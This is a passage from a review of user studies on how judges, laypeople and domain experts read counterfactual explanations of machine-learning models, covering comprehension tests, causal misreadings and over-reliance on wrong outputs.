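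The text on the screen presented the counterfactuals as hypothetical, with "hypothetically" in bold and a question about the "original defendant". But the tutorial also described them as versions of the defendant that "aren't true but could be true", which a judge might take to mean that the facts were still uncertain.

Some of the quotations fit this account well. P1's complaint about being offered "two choices and one set of answers" concerned the form of the question. P4 had been answering as though "supposed to assume that one of these risk factors had changed". P4 may have known that the change was imaginary and thought that the task was to decide the imaginary case, as law students do in exams. P4 would then have misunderstood the exercise, not the defendant's record. That would be less worrying, because nobody asks a judge in a real courtroom to decide an imaginary case. P8's remark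 that the man had "only got one failure to appear" sounds more like a mistake about the facts.

This account does little to explain why the judges ignored the explanations after the correction. They may have been right to ignore them. A judge who bases a decision on the charge and the record, and gives the recommendation no weight, doesn't need to know how the recommendation would change. If the judges decided this way, the designers were wrong about what judges need.

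Judges often have their own reasons for setting a risk score aside. Esthappan describes one who routinely dismissed high scores if they rested on a long criminal history and the current charge was minor, such as possession of a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. The same judge detained a man with a low score because of the weapon he had carried. Judges may also ignore a tool for reasons unrelated to its output. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) attributes Pennsylvania judges' failure to use a sentencing risk tool partly to poor communication with them and to differing county practices.

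This defense works for P7, who claimed not to look at the recommendations, but not for P2, who was willing to accept a recommendation at either end of the scale without checking the individual factors. A judge like P2 ought to know if one edit to the record would move such a recommendation several steps. One of the judges in Esthappan's study similarly found scores most useful when they were very high or very low. Another, faced with a high score, wanted to understand how the tool had arrived at it. So there is some demand for explanations among judges, though this judge might have learned more from a list of the points for each factor than from a counterfactual.

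On this evidence, it seems most likely to me that the request for a second decision encouraged the initial misreading, and that many of the judges then ignored the explanations because the recommendation mattered little to them. Legal training may have contributed to both, but the study provides no separate evidence of this.

Researchers could distinguish these accounts by varying one factor at a time. To test the role of legal training, they could give the same cases to prosecutors, defense lawyers and the pretrial officers who present the scores in court. If legal training causes the misreadings, the lawyers should misread the counterfactuals more often than officers who never studied law.

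Asking judges to choose a release option a second time may have suggested to them that the facts of the case had changed. To test this, researchers could instead ask half of a group of judges how much weight the recommendation deserves. If the request for a second decision caused the confusion, those judges should rarely mistake the hypothetical changes in the explanation for real ones.

The judges may have reasonably ignored the explanations because they were indifferent to the score. If so, judges whose decisions depend most on seeing the recommendation should make the most use of the counterfactuals. Researchers could test this by first measuring how much each judge depends on the recommendation, showing it in some cases and withholding it in others. If the most dependent judges ignore the counterfactuals as readily as P7 did, indifference to the score is not the reason.

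Yacoby and colleagues also suggest letting judges check for themselves what the model would recommend if a detail of the case were different, for example if the defendant had not missed a particular court date. A judge who has just typed in a hypothetical change is unlikely to mistake it for a fact about the defendant, and would check only the factors that already seemed doubtful. P4 described a similar use.

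## Comprehension tests scored against the intended reading

The comprehension questions given to the judges missed the main misreading because a judge who had misread the explanation could still answer them correctly. A better test would use questions that readers answer differently depending on whether they understood the explanation as intended or misread it. Some of these must be questions that can't be answered from the explanation, because a reader who infers too much from it will answer them anyway.

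Xuan and colleagues built a test of this kind in 2023. For each explanation, they wrote some claims that it shows to be true or false and others about information it doesn't specify. Participants marked each claim "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". In the college example, "had b been 2, you would have passed" shows that the applicant would pass with a grade of 4 and two years' experience. The right answer to the claim that experience counts for more than the grade is "cannot infer", because the explanation doesn't settle it, even though anyone who knew the formula could work out that the claim is false.

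### One counterfactual, 200 readers

The 200 participants were UK adults recruited online. Most (79%) reported little or no knowledge of machine learning, and about 70% had no technical education or job. They read about a home health system that used a model to predict whether someone was at high or low risk of a disease such as diabetes. The model was either a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the college's formula does, or a decision tree, which works through a series of yes-or-no questions. Both are simple enough that the researchers could check every explanation against the model and rule out a faulty explanation as the cause of a wrong answer.

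In one case, a high-risk user received the counterfactual explanation that a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 29 would have led to a prediction of low risk. The note underneath had "SMALLEST" in capitals, in a sentence describing this as the smallest possible change to the two values. Each participant judged the third claim below and one of the first two, chosen at random.

| Claim | Right answer | Reason |
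| --- | --- | --- |
| With a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35, the result would have stayed the same | True | This is less of a change than the smallest one that works |
| With a BMI of 29 and glucose unchanged, the result would have been low risk | False | This is also less of a change than the smallest one that works |
| BMI and glucose are the most influential of the seven features | Cannot infer | The explanation doesn't rank features |

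On the claims that the counterfactual settled, 53% of answers were right. On the claim about importance, 39% were.

With three options, random guessing would score 33% on either kind of claim. Given 200 answers, 39% is too close to 33% to show that the group did better than chance. The 53% is harder to interpret, because a reader who never considered "cannot infer" and guessed between the other two answers would get half of the settled claims right and none of the open ones.

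The settled claims are also harder than they look, because both depend on the word "smallest". A reader could understand that a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 29 would have meant low risk without realizing that any smaller change in the same direction would not have been enough. The 53% therefore measures how many people grasped a fairly subtle consequence of the explanation, and probably understates how many understood the basic sentence.

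Some of the other 61% may have answered "false" rather than taking the counterfactual for a ranking. That is also an over-reading, but the opposite one. Xuan and colleagues report that people tended to treat the named features as the most important, but they don't say how many answered "true" and how many "false".

### Easier explanations, more over-reading

The same people judged claims about three other kinds of explanation: a bar chart of how much each feature matters to the model overall (feature importance), a chart of how the prediction changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed (a decision surface), and the model itself, shown as an equation or a tree. The paper reports the scores on open claims for these three only in a chart, so the values below are approximations based on its regression coefficients.

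| Explanation | Right on settled claims | Right on open claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

People understood the two charts best but also read the most into them that wasn't there, which is why the paper calls comprehension a double-edged sword. On the open claims, people did significantly better with counterfactuals than with any of the three alternatives, but they still did badly.

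The comparison with the decision surface is the fairest because both cases used the same open claim, that the two features shown were the most influential. The open claim about feature importance was different. One version was that raising someone's BMI and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Most people have heard that older and heavier people are more prone to diabetes, so they may have answered from general knowledge without misreading the chart.

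Confusion may also explain part of the lead for counterfactuals. A puzzled reader who picks "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know" will be right by accident when the explanation leaves the claim open. On average, participants chose this answer for about 1.9 of their eight claims. Going by the scores in the table, about 1.1 of those choices were correct, and the other 0.8 or so were for claims that the explanation did settle. Xuan and colleagues checked whether unsure participants were using the option as a default and found that they chose it only slightly more often than average. This is somewhat reassuring, but they don't report the check separately for counterfactuals.

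Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 72 on settled claims and 67 on open ones. For all four explanations, people who were right about the settled claim were significantly more confident than people who were wrong. On the open claims, people who were wrong tended to be more confident, but the difference was significant only for feature importance and the model itself, not for decision surfaces or counterfactuals. The study therefore doesn't show that people who over-read a counterfactual are more or less confident than people who don't.

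Participants also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than both charts and as the least detailed of the four explanations. This gives little support to the earlier worry that a short counterfactual feels deceptively easy, though participants had the other explanations to compare it with.

### Correcting an over-reading

Three years later, some of the same researchers studied how people reach these conclusions and whether anything could change their minds. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The interviews concerned an applicant called Alex, who needed a score of 50 to get a higher credit limit but had received 31 from a neural network.

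The participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time. These were a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. For each explanation they answered four questions and described their reasoning:

- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did the current value of a given feature help or hurt?
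- Would raising that feature raise or lower the score?
- What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

The counterfactual answers only the last question. All nine participants understood that Alex would have to make the suggested changes together, but seven also took the features in the counterfactual to be the most important ones. Four inferred from the direction of a change whether the current value had helped or hurt. P6, for example, reasoned that if a feature had to go up, it must have been lowering the score.

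This result is stronger than the 39% in one respect, because these participants had no claim about importance to agree or disagree with, and their spoken reasoning shows that they got the ranking from the counterfactual itself. However, the question implied that there was a ranking, and nine interviews are too few to estimate a rate.

Xuan and colleagues compare explanations to what programmers call leaky abstractions, simplifications that work until the user needs to know something they hide. A reader has to know how the program chose a counterfactual to see why it doesn't rank features. The participants didn't know, so they made a plausible guess and reasoned from that.

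The interviewers then tried two remedies. The first was to put all three explanations on one screen, so that participants could find the answer to every question there. People mostly stuck with the explanation they liked best and used the others to confirm what they already thought. P6 had concluded from a curve that the number of loans was helping Alex's score, and took the counterfactual as further proof because it did not include more loans. The second remedy was a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. After reading a feature attribution, P8 still regarded the features in the counterfactual as important. The chatbot had given P8 the right information about importance but had not mentioned that the counterfactual could not provide it.

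The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide it. If not, the chatbot tells the user why, then shows an explanation that can.

An online test of the Navigator included 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. One group saw only an explanation. Another could also question a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but offered no alternative, and a third group used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without a chatbot. For six of them, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

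| Share of right answers | Explanation only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attribution, unanswerable questions | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16% | 34% | 61% |
| Feature attribution, answerable questions | 68% | 79% | 80% |

Stating an explanation's limits helped, and adding a suitable second explanation helped more. The researchers think this is because readers who learn only that the first explanation can't answer their question still want an answer. Seeing an explanation that does answer it may also make the limits of the first one clearer.

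The online test did not include counterfactuals, so it is unknown whether the Navigator would correct the belief that counterfactuals rank features. The test also had no group that received the second explanation without the statement of limits, so the only evidence that the second explanation isn't enough on its own comes from the nine interviews.

Some of the improvement may also reflect practice. Immediately before the test, the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants, and their instructions suggested questions much like those in the test. Their scores on the answerable questions also went up, which would not have happened if they had merely learned to answer "cannot tell" more often.

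### Predicting the model's output

Other researchers test understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do in new cases, which is a less direct measure of how they read an explanation. The applicant who learns that two years' experience would have got her a pass may understand the sentence exactly as intended and still not know what happens to someone with a grade of 3. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that the reader misread the explanation, though a good score does show that she has learned something true about the model.

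Warren and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated diabetes app. Counterfactual-style explanations helped people identify the feature that had determined the app's advice, but did not help them predict its advice.

In a 2022 experiment, Warren and colleagues asked 127 people recruited online to predict the output of an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: gender, weight, units drunk, length of the drinking session, and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants first made 40 predictions with feedback. After each prediction, a third of them read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another third read a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and the rest read only that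 John was over the limit. All participants then made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations.

Across both rounds, the counterfactual group got 63.6% right, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant, and it amounts to fewer than two extra right answers in every 40. Choosing between "over" and "under" at random would give 50%. The counterfactual group also improved no more from the first round to the second than the other groups did.

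The type of feature mattered more. People did better on questions about gender or stomach fullness than on questions about weight or duration, and they improved with practice only on the first two. Warren and colleagues had expected this from the psychology of how people imagine alternatives. But the pattern was the same in all three groups, including the one that never saw an explanation, so it is weak evidence about how people read counterfactuals. A feature with two values may be easier to track than one with dozens. The number of units, which took only four values, was also easier than weight or duration. If people find features with many values harder, that could matter in medicine, where many of the features a model uses, such as heart rate and blood pressure, are continuous.

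People also bring beliefs about alcohol to such a task. *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) avoided this with a game in which players feed imaginary aliens. A player chooses a combination of plants, and the aliens multiply or die off according to a rule the player has to discover. In one version, the growth rate rises with the amount of plant 2, but only if there is also the right amount of plant 4 or plant 5. At intervals, players see what they could have chosen for a better result. Players who saw these explanations did better than players who saw none, and rated the game's feedback as more usable.

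*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), an earlier experiment with the same game, compared two ways of choosing the counterfactual. For some of the 100 players, the program picked the closest combination that would have worked better. For the others, it could pick only from combinations in the model's training data. Designers add restrictions like this one to avoid impossible suggestions, such as the grade-point average of −1.6 in the law school example. Players learned more from the closest counterfactuals, although the researchers had expected the restricted ones to teach them more. The two groups gave similar answers when asked how useful and understandable the feedback was.

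A possible reason is that the restricted counterfactuals had to change more features at once, which makes it harder to see which change made the difference. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that players found the closest alternatives more plausible because they resembled what the players had just done. This may not hold for experts. Players had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, but a physician would notice if a counterfactual described a patient who could not exist, and might stop paying attention to the explanations.

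The most recent of these tests gave participants far more counterfactuals than the earlier ones. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, April 2026) reports a laboratory study of 64 students in Karlsruhe. The paper describes them as non-experts, but all were taking technical or engineering degrees and about half studied computer science. They spent half an hour with a model whose features were labelled only with letters, and could generate counterfactuals ten at a time, as often as they liked. Afterwards they were asked to identify the features that affected the output, predict the output for new cases, and say which change would reverse it.

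One group could use sliders to make a feature more or less likely to change, or to lock it, which are choices designers normally make. The program set the sliders at random for a second group and left them in the neutral position for a third. Kölmel and colleagues argue that the groups had equal access to information, since everyone could keep generating counterfactuals, and differed only in who controlled the settings.

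Control made no significant difference to understanding. Average scores were 7.4 out of 10 with control, 7.7 with random settings and 7.7 with fixed settings. Students with control reported more frustration than either other group and rated their own understanding lower than students with fixed settings did. With about 21 students per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Scores were also high in all three groups, which left limited room for improvement.

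Guessing would probably have earned about half marks, and the students had little besides the counterfactuals to learn from, because the ten cases they started with all had the same predicted output. Given their high scores, readers can evidently learn which features a model uses from dozens of counterfactuals, though not from a single one, at least when the model is simple and the readers are technical students with half an hour to spare.

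### What carries over to domain experts

None of these studies recruited domain experts. The closest evidence compares participants by education and technical training. In the 2023 test, people with a technical background got slightly more of the four settled claims right than everyone else (2.7 versus 2.5). On open claims, neither a technical background nor knowledge of machine learning made a significant difference, although very few participants knew much about machine learning.

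Each further level of education, such as from a bachelor's degree to a graduate one, was associated with only about 0.17 more correct answers out of four on the open claims. At that rate, people with graduate degrees would still get only about a third right. Judges and physicians are at least that well educated, so a reasonable first guess is that they would over-read a counterfactual slightly less often than the average participant.

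It isn't clear that knowing the subject helps, because readers didn't know how the program picks a counterfactual, which a cardiologist, for example, doesn't learn in medical school. Xuan and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2022 in which even data scientists, who build models, misused tools for interpreting them or made false assumptions about feature attributions.

Expertise also makes the test harder to score. A physician judging the statement that BMI and glucose are the most influential features in a diabetes model may answer "true" because doctors measure glucose to diagnose diabetes. She would have misunderstood the task, but she may not have read anything into the counterfactual. Kölmel and colleagues note more generally that when a model agrees with what people already believe, it is hard to tell whether they have understood it or are repeating their beliefs. When it disagrees,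 their beliefs may distort what they learn.

They solved this by labeling the features with letters, and Kuhl and colleagues used imaginary plants for a similar reason. This works well for laypeople, but it prevents experts from using their domain knowledge. A cardiologist reasoning about features A to E is in the same position as any other well-educated participant. A test that keeps the real features needs a comparison group of experts who see the same predictions without the counterfactual, so that researchers can measure how much the counterfactual changes the experts' answers.

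The scored tests also mostly measure what people conclude about the model, especially which features affect its output. The judges' mistake was about the defendant, and it appeared when they had to decide what to do with him. Participants in the 2023 test did not have to decide anything about the person with high glucose, and no claim tested whether they thought that person's glucose really was 150.

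## Experiments on beliefs about causes

Someone could pass all of those comprehension tests and still form a false belief about the world. For example, she might understand that a model would have predicted a higher salary for a man if he had a penthouse, but conclude that renting one would get him a raise.

Tešić and Hahn tested in 2022 whether counterfactual explanations lead people to confuse predicting with causing. Their participants were laypeople.

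### Advice for Tom

In the first experiment, 93 adults from the UK and Ireland had to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine features one at a time: Tom's education, whether he worked in the public or private sector, how long he slept, and whether he owned a smart watch, owned an office plant, got expensive haircuts, wore expensive clothes, went skiing several times a year or rented a penthouse. Tešić and Hahn made up this list instead of taking it from a real model. They wanted it to include some likely causes of a high salary, some likely effects of one, and some things with no obvious connection to it.

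About a third of the participants were told nothing about AI. Another third read that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The rest read the same prediction along with a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each feature, participants then answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 100. One, measuring expectation, asked whether they would expect employees with an office plant to have a higher salary. The other, measuring recommended action, asked whether they would advise Tom to get an office plant in the hope of raising his salary. Someone who distinguishes what predicts salary from what causes it should sometimes give very different answers to the two.

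| Feature | Does it go with a higher salary? | Should Tom do it to earn more? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced degree | Yes | Yes |
| Penthouse | Yes | No |
| Office plant | No | No |

Tešić and Hahn asked people both what they would advise and what they expected, so they could check whether the advice changed while the expectation stayed the same. If they had asked only for advice, a higher rating could have meant that the AI had persuaded people that office plants predict high salaries.

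People who read the counterfactuals recommended the actions more strongly than people who saw only the prediction (p < .001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect), but their expectations were not significantly higher (p = .36). Seeing only the prediction raised expectations compared with hearing nothing about AI (p = .03), but did not significantly raise recommendations (p = .74). Tešić and Hahn concluded that the counterfactuals had changed people's beliefs about causes.

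The effect was small, with participants' group accounting for about 3% of the variation in their recommendations (eta squared = .03). The explanations made no significant difference to recommendations about education and sector. Participants already thought a degree or a change of sector would help Tom, so their ratings had little room to rise. The effect came from the other seven features, most of which participants had little reason to regard as causes.

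The 3% also suggests a problem with the statistics. It matches the reported test result if the sample is 837 separate ratings (93 people times nine features), but the same result would give about 28% if the sample were 93 people. The tests therefore seem to treat each person's nine answers as if they came from nine different people. This usually makes a result look more certain than it is, so a replication is stronger evidence here than a very low p-value.

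### Adding a warning

The second experiment included such a replication, with 271 new participants. It also tested a remedy by having half of the participants read a note that correlation does not imply causation, adapted to what their group had seen. The version for people who saw counterfactuals explained that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes a higher salary.

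| Comparison | Expectation | Recommended action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction alone, compared with no AI (no note) | Higher (p = .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
| Counterfactual, compared with prediction alone (no note) | No significant difference (p = .31) | Higher (p = .02) |
| Prediction with the note, compared with prediction without it | No significant difference (p = .68) | No significant difference (p = .39) |
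| Counterfactual with the note, compared with counterfactual without it | No significant difference (p = .59) | Lower (p = .01) |
| Counterfactual with the note, compared with no AI with the note | Higher (p = .01) | Higher (p = .002) |

The counterfactuals again raised recommendations without significantly raising expectations, though the evidence was weaker than in the first experiment. This time the prediction alone also made people readier to recommend the actions. So a reader can start to treat a feature as something to act on without seeing any explanation, and the counterfactual adds to that. (These values come from a table in the preprint. The version published in the journal *Patterns* that December has the same design and results but leaves the table out of the article.)

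The note removed the extra effect of the counterfactuals, bringing recommendations down to about the level of the group that saw only a prediction. It did not make people doubt that the features predicted salary, which is what a designer would want from a warning. But recommendations stayed well above those of people who had heard nothing about AI, so the note did not remove all of the AI system's influence.

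This remedy would also be hard to use outside an experiment. Participants saw the note on its own page and got a reminder before they answered the questions, in a study that took under nine minutes. Some may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. A physician who saw the same warning beside every prediction for a year would probably stop reading it.

### Is advice a fair measure of causal belief?

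The wording of the question supports treating the ratings as a measure of beliefs about causes. Participants rated whether Tom should do something "with the hope of increasing" his salary, and recommending a penthouse for that purpose makes little sense unless it might help. For some features, the researchers also told participants to assume that Tom had the time and money, so that they would not rate an action lower because of the time or money it required.

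Even so, a person can recommend an action that they think is unlikely to work. An office plant costs little, so someone might suggest that Tom buy one even if they think there is only a 5% chance that it would help. People's choices of action can also be a poor guide to what they know about causes. In *Treating symptoms or root causes* (2026), lay participants given information about causal mechanisms processed it superficially and tended to prefer fixing symptoms.

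The two questions also differ in whom they are about, and the conclusion doesn't account for this. The expectation question was about employees in general, whereas the action question and the counterfactuals were about Tom. Reading about Tom could make people more optimistic about what would work for him without changing their view of employees in general. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask both questions about the same person, or both about employees in general.

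Participants may also have thought that the AI had evidence they lacked. The instructions introduced the system as something they had found "in your search for ways to help your friend", which makes it sound like a source of advice. A cooperative reader could reasonably assume that it mentioned office plants because they were worth trying. If the AI had merely convinced people that office plants go with high salaries, their expectations should have risen too, and they did not rise significantly. But people may still have believed that the system knew what works.

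The experiments also did not include any other kind of explanation. The prediction-only group did not know how much each feature mattered to the system, while the counterfactual group learned that changing any one of the nine features could reverse the prediction. Any explanation with this information might have had the same effect. The interviews in *EUCA* (2021) suggest this, because end users also tended to interpret feature attributions as causal. One participant responded, "I can not change my age, but I'm able to reduce my weights."

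Experiments from 2023 with a drink-driving app and a fictional chemical-safety app compared counterfactuals with plain "because" sentences. Lay participants predicted the app's outputs equally well after either kind of explanation. When they had to decide whether they would drive or handle a chemical themselves, their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactuals, but only in half of the 16 cases. As with Tom, the counterfactuals affected what people would do more than what they would predict. If counterfactuals worked only by suggesting a cause, "because" sentences should have worked at least as well. Perhaps imagining an alternative makes people think about what to do, whatever they believe about causes.

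Together, the Tom experiments are good evidence that counterfactuals make laypeople somewhat more willing to act on a feature. The most natural explanation is that counterfactuals change what people believe about causes, but the experiments don't rule out other explanations.

### Experts

No controlled study seems to have tested whether counterfactual explanations change what domain experts believe about causes. The closest is an experiment with feature attributions. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, asked 153 people working in the German real-estate industry to estimate the price per square meter of apartments. The apartments differed in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The experts first used sliders to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the price. They then priced eight apartments with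 no help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and feature attributions. Finally, they set the sliders again without help.

Experts who had seen only predictions changed their sliders by €165 on average, about as much as those who had received no help (€166). Those who had also seen the attributions changed them by €299, and their beliefs moved about a quarter of the way towards the attributions. So people with years in the industry still learned about the market from an explanation of a model.

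The experts learned selectively, however. An attribution had about 50% more influence when it matched an expert's earlier belief about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. When experts were highly confident in that belief, a matching attribution had about three times as much influence as one that did not match.

The experts also applied what they had learned from the attributions to another city. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the attributions had linked a larger share of Green voters with higher prices. Bauer and colleagues then asked the experts to estimate the price of an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. For a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen the attributions gave an average of €3,140, compared with €5,141 from those who had seen only predictions, but their estimates were no more accurate.

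This shows that an explanation can change experts' beliefs about the world, but not that they mistook a predictor for a cause. Green voters presumably don't push up prices by voting. They may live in districts that are expensive for other reasons. An appraiser who uses them as a sign of an expensive district has made no mistake, because her job is to predict the price. A judge assessing a defendant's risk also mainly needs a prediction. Mistaking a predictor for a cause is more serious for a physician choosing a treatment, because she has to know what effect the treatment would have.

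Real-estate professionals can also treat a model's hypothetical cases as evidence. One of five interviewed for *Comparables XAI* (2026) welcomed hypothetical properties with "AI-generated labels" as "additional references". Appraisers normally use real sales as references, but a hypothetical property adds no information about the market.

Medical researchers' papers offer some indirect but mixed evidence about how scientists read counterfactuals. The 2023 paper *Revealing the impact of psychiatric comorbidities on treatment outcome in early psychosis* describes counterfactual explanation as a way to understand "the causal relationships between events and outcomes". *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways* reports that all of its counterfactuals reversed the model's prediction of high blood sugar, and presents this as a sign that they could be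 clinically valid. But the program was designed to find counterfactuals that reverse the prediction, so this result is not evidence that a patient's blood sugar would fall.

Other papers are more careful. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a stroke study that uses a form of counterfactual analysis, warns that its explanations can suggest hypotheses but do not establish causes. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* also notes that an explanation does not prove that "changing the highlighted variable would change the outcome". However, a sentence in a journal article may be a stock phrase, and it doesn't show what the researchers would prescribe.

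Experts can use a counterfactual to investigate causes without misreading it. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a view in which explanations help scientists find experiments worth running. For example, a researcher might read that a lower level of some protein would have changed a prediction, and then test the protein in the laboratory. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out conditions under which changing a model's input indicates a direct cause. Those conditions are harder to rely on when relevant features are missing from the data, as they often are in medicine.

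### Would expertise protect against the causal reading?

The Tom experiments give one reason to think so. The counterfactuals made no significant difference for education and sector, where people already had firm beliefs, and experts have firm beliefs about many more features. Knowledge also helped in the 2023 app experiments when the researchers reversed all of the app's outputs and explanations, so that drinking less, for example, put someone over the limit. Participants rated these explanations as much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, and their predictions agreed with the faulty app 42% of the time for alcohol and 52% for chemicals. They evidently noticed that the claims about alcohol were wrong. *Treating symptoms or root causes* also argues that experts would be less drawn to fixing symptoms, because they know more about causes in their field, but its experiment included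 no experts.

Experts' firm beliefs can be wrong, though, and the real-estate professionals gave the most weight to explanations that agreed with their own beliefs. A physician who already suspects that a protein causes a disease may take a counterfactual about it as confirmation, even if the protein is only a by-product of the disease. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that experts outside their own field tend to force what they see into explanations they know. A cardiologist reading about an AI model may do the same, since the subject is partly outside her field.

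Scientific training may cause another misunderstanding. According to *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), researchers in causal inference use "counterfactual" for the outcome that would have followed a different treatment, and compare outcomes to estimate the treatment's effect. A physician who knows the term from clinical research could reasonably expect a counterfactual explanation to estimate what a treatment does. Most of Tom's advisers had probably never encountered that usage.

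I suspect expertise protects readers from mistaking a counterfactual for a causal claim when medicine has already settled the causal question. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* uses counterfactuals to find changes in blood markers that would move a patient's predicted stage from cirrhosis to healthy. A liver specialist knows which of these markers only reflect liver damage, and would not expect to cure the patient by correcting them. She would not know this about a newly discovered marker, and could easily think of a plausible way for it to cause the damage.

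## Experiments on reliance and over-trust

Reliance means acting on a model's output. A liver specialist may know that correcting a blood marker won't cure her patient and still accept the model's wrong prediction of how far the disease has advanced. Researchers can measure reliance without asking what she believes, by showing her both correct and incorrect outputs and counting how often she accepts each kind.

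Over-reliance is following an incorrect output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure the two, uses "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A physician who rejects every output never over-relies, but she gets no benefit from the model. A fall in over-reliance is therefore an improvement only if she hasn't become just as reluctant to accept correct outputs.

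Experts do follow wrong outputs. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced readers it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers made enough errors that a good explanation could help further.

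### Stroke therapists and a model that was mostly wrong

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust*, tested whether counterfactuals provide that help. They recruited seven therapists with an average of about 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with none. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They scored the movement from 0 to 2 on how close the hand came to its target, and on whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning back. They gave a first score from the video alone, then saw a neural network's score with an explanation, and then gave a final score.

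In one condition, the explanation was a feature attribution, a chart of the three most important features that compared the patient's affected and unaffected sides. In the other, participants saw the same chart plus counterfactuals in text. In one counterfactual, lower values for a shoulder measurement and an elbow measurement would have changed the network's score from 2 to 0. Everyone completed both conditions, in random order, and made eight decisions in each. The network was wrong in five of the eight cases.

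Lee and Chew expected counterfactuals to make people review the AI's score more critically, because readers have to think about how the score could have been different. Their main reported result was a 21% reduction in over-reliance on wrong outputs, but that figure is the fall in wrong decisions of every kind (29 out of 136), and most of the fall came from the students.

| With counterfactuals added | Therapists | Laypeople |
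| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer wrong decisions | 5 of 56 (9%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Fewer wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Fewer right outputs accepted | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The paper divides all of these counts by the total number of decisions, but dividing them by the number of wrong or right outputs, as in the table, shows the pattern more clearly. Over-reliance in the strict sense fell by much more than 21%, because the two groups together accepted 39 fewer of the 85 wrong outputs. They also rejected 10 more of the 51 right ones.

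The laypeople seem to have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The therapists' acceptance of both right and wrong outputs fell by about 30 percentage points, as we would expect if the counterfactuals had simply made them more suspicious of the AI. Their decisions improved slightly overall (p < 0.1) because most of the outputs they saw were wrong.

### How often the AI has to be wrong

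These counts allow a rough calculation, which is not in the paper, of when the counterfactuals would do more good than harm. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. Adding counterfactuals changes the share of right decisions by:

therapists: e × 11/35 − (1 − e) × 6/21

laypeople: e × 28/50 − (1 − e) × 4/30

The first term is the gain from rejecting more wrong outputs, and the second is the loss from rejecting more right ones. They cancel out when the AI's error rate, e, is about 48% for therapists and about 19% for laypeople. Below those rates, each group would do better without the counterfactuals.

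| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Therapists, change in right decisions per 100 | Laypeople, change in right decisions per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62.5% (as in the experiment) | 9 more | 30 more |
| 50% | 1 more | 21 more |
| 20% | 17 fewer | About the same |
| 10% | 23 fewer | 6 fewer |

Few hospitals would use a model that was wrong half the time, and Lee and Chew's network was much better than that. On patients it had not been trained on, its F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation. They chose cases that made it look less accurate. Such choices are common because, as *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) points out, people have little opportunity to over-rely on a near-perfect model.

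The calculation assumes that therapists would react to each output in the same way if the AI were usually right, but they probably wouldn't. A therapist who has just seen the AI misjudge several patients has good reason to doubt its next score, so the same therapists might have rejected fewer correct outputs from a better model. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious.

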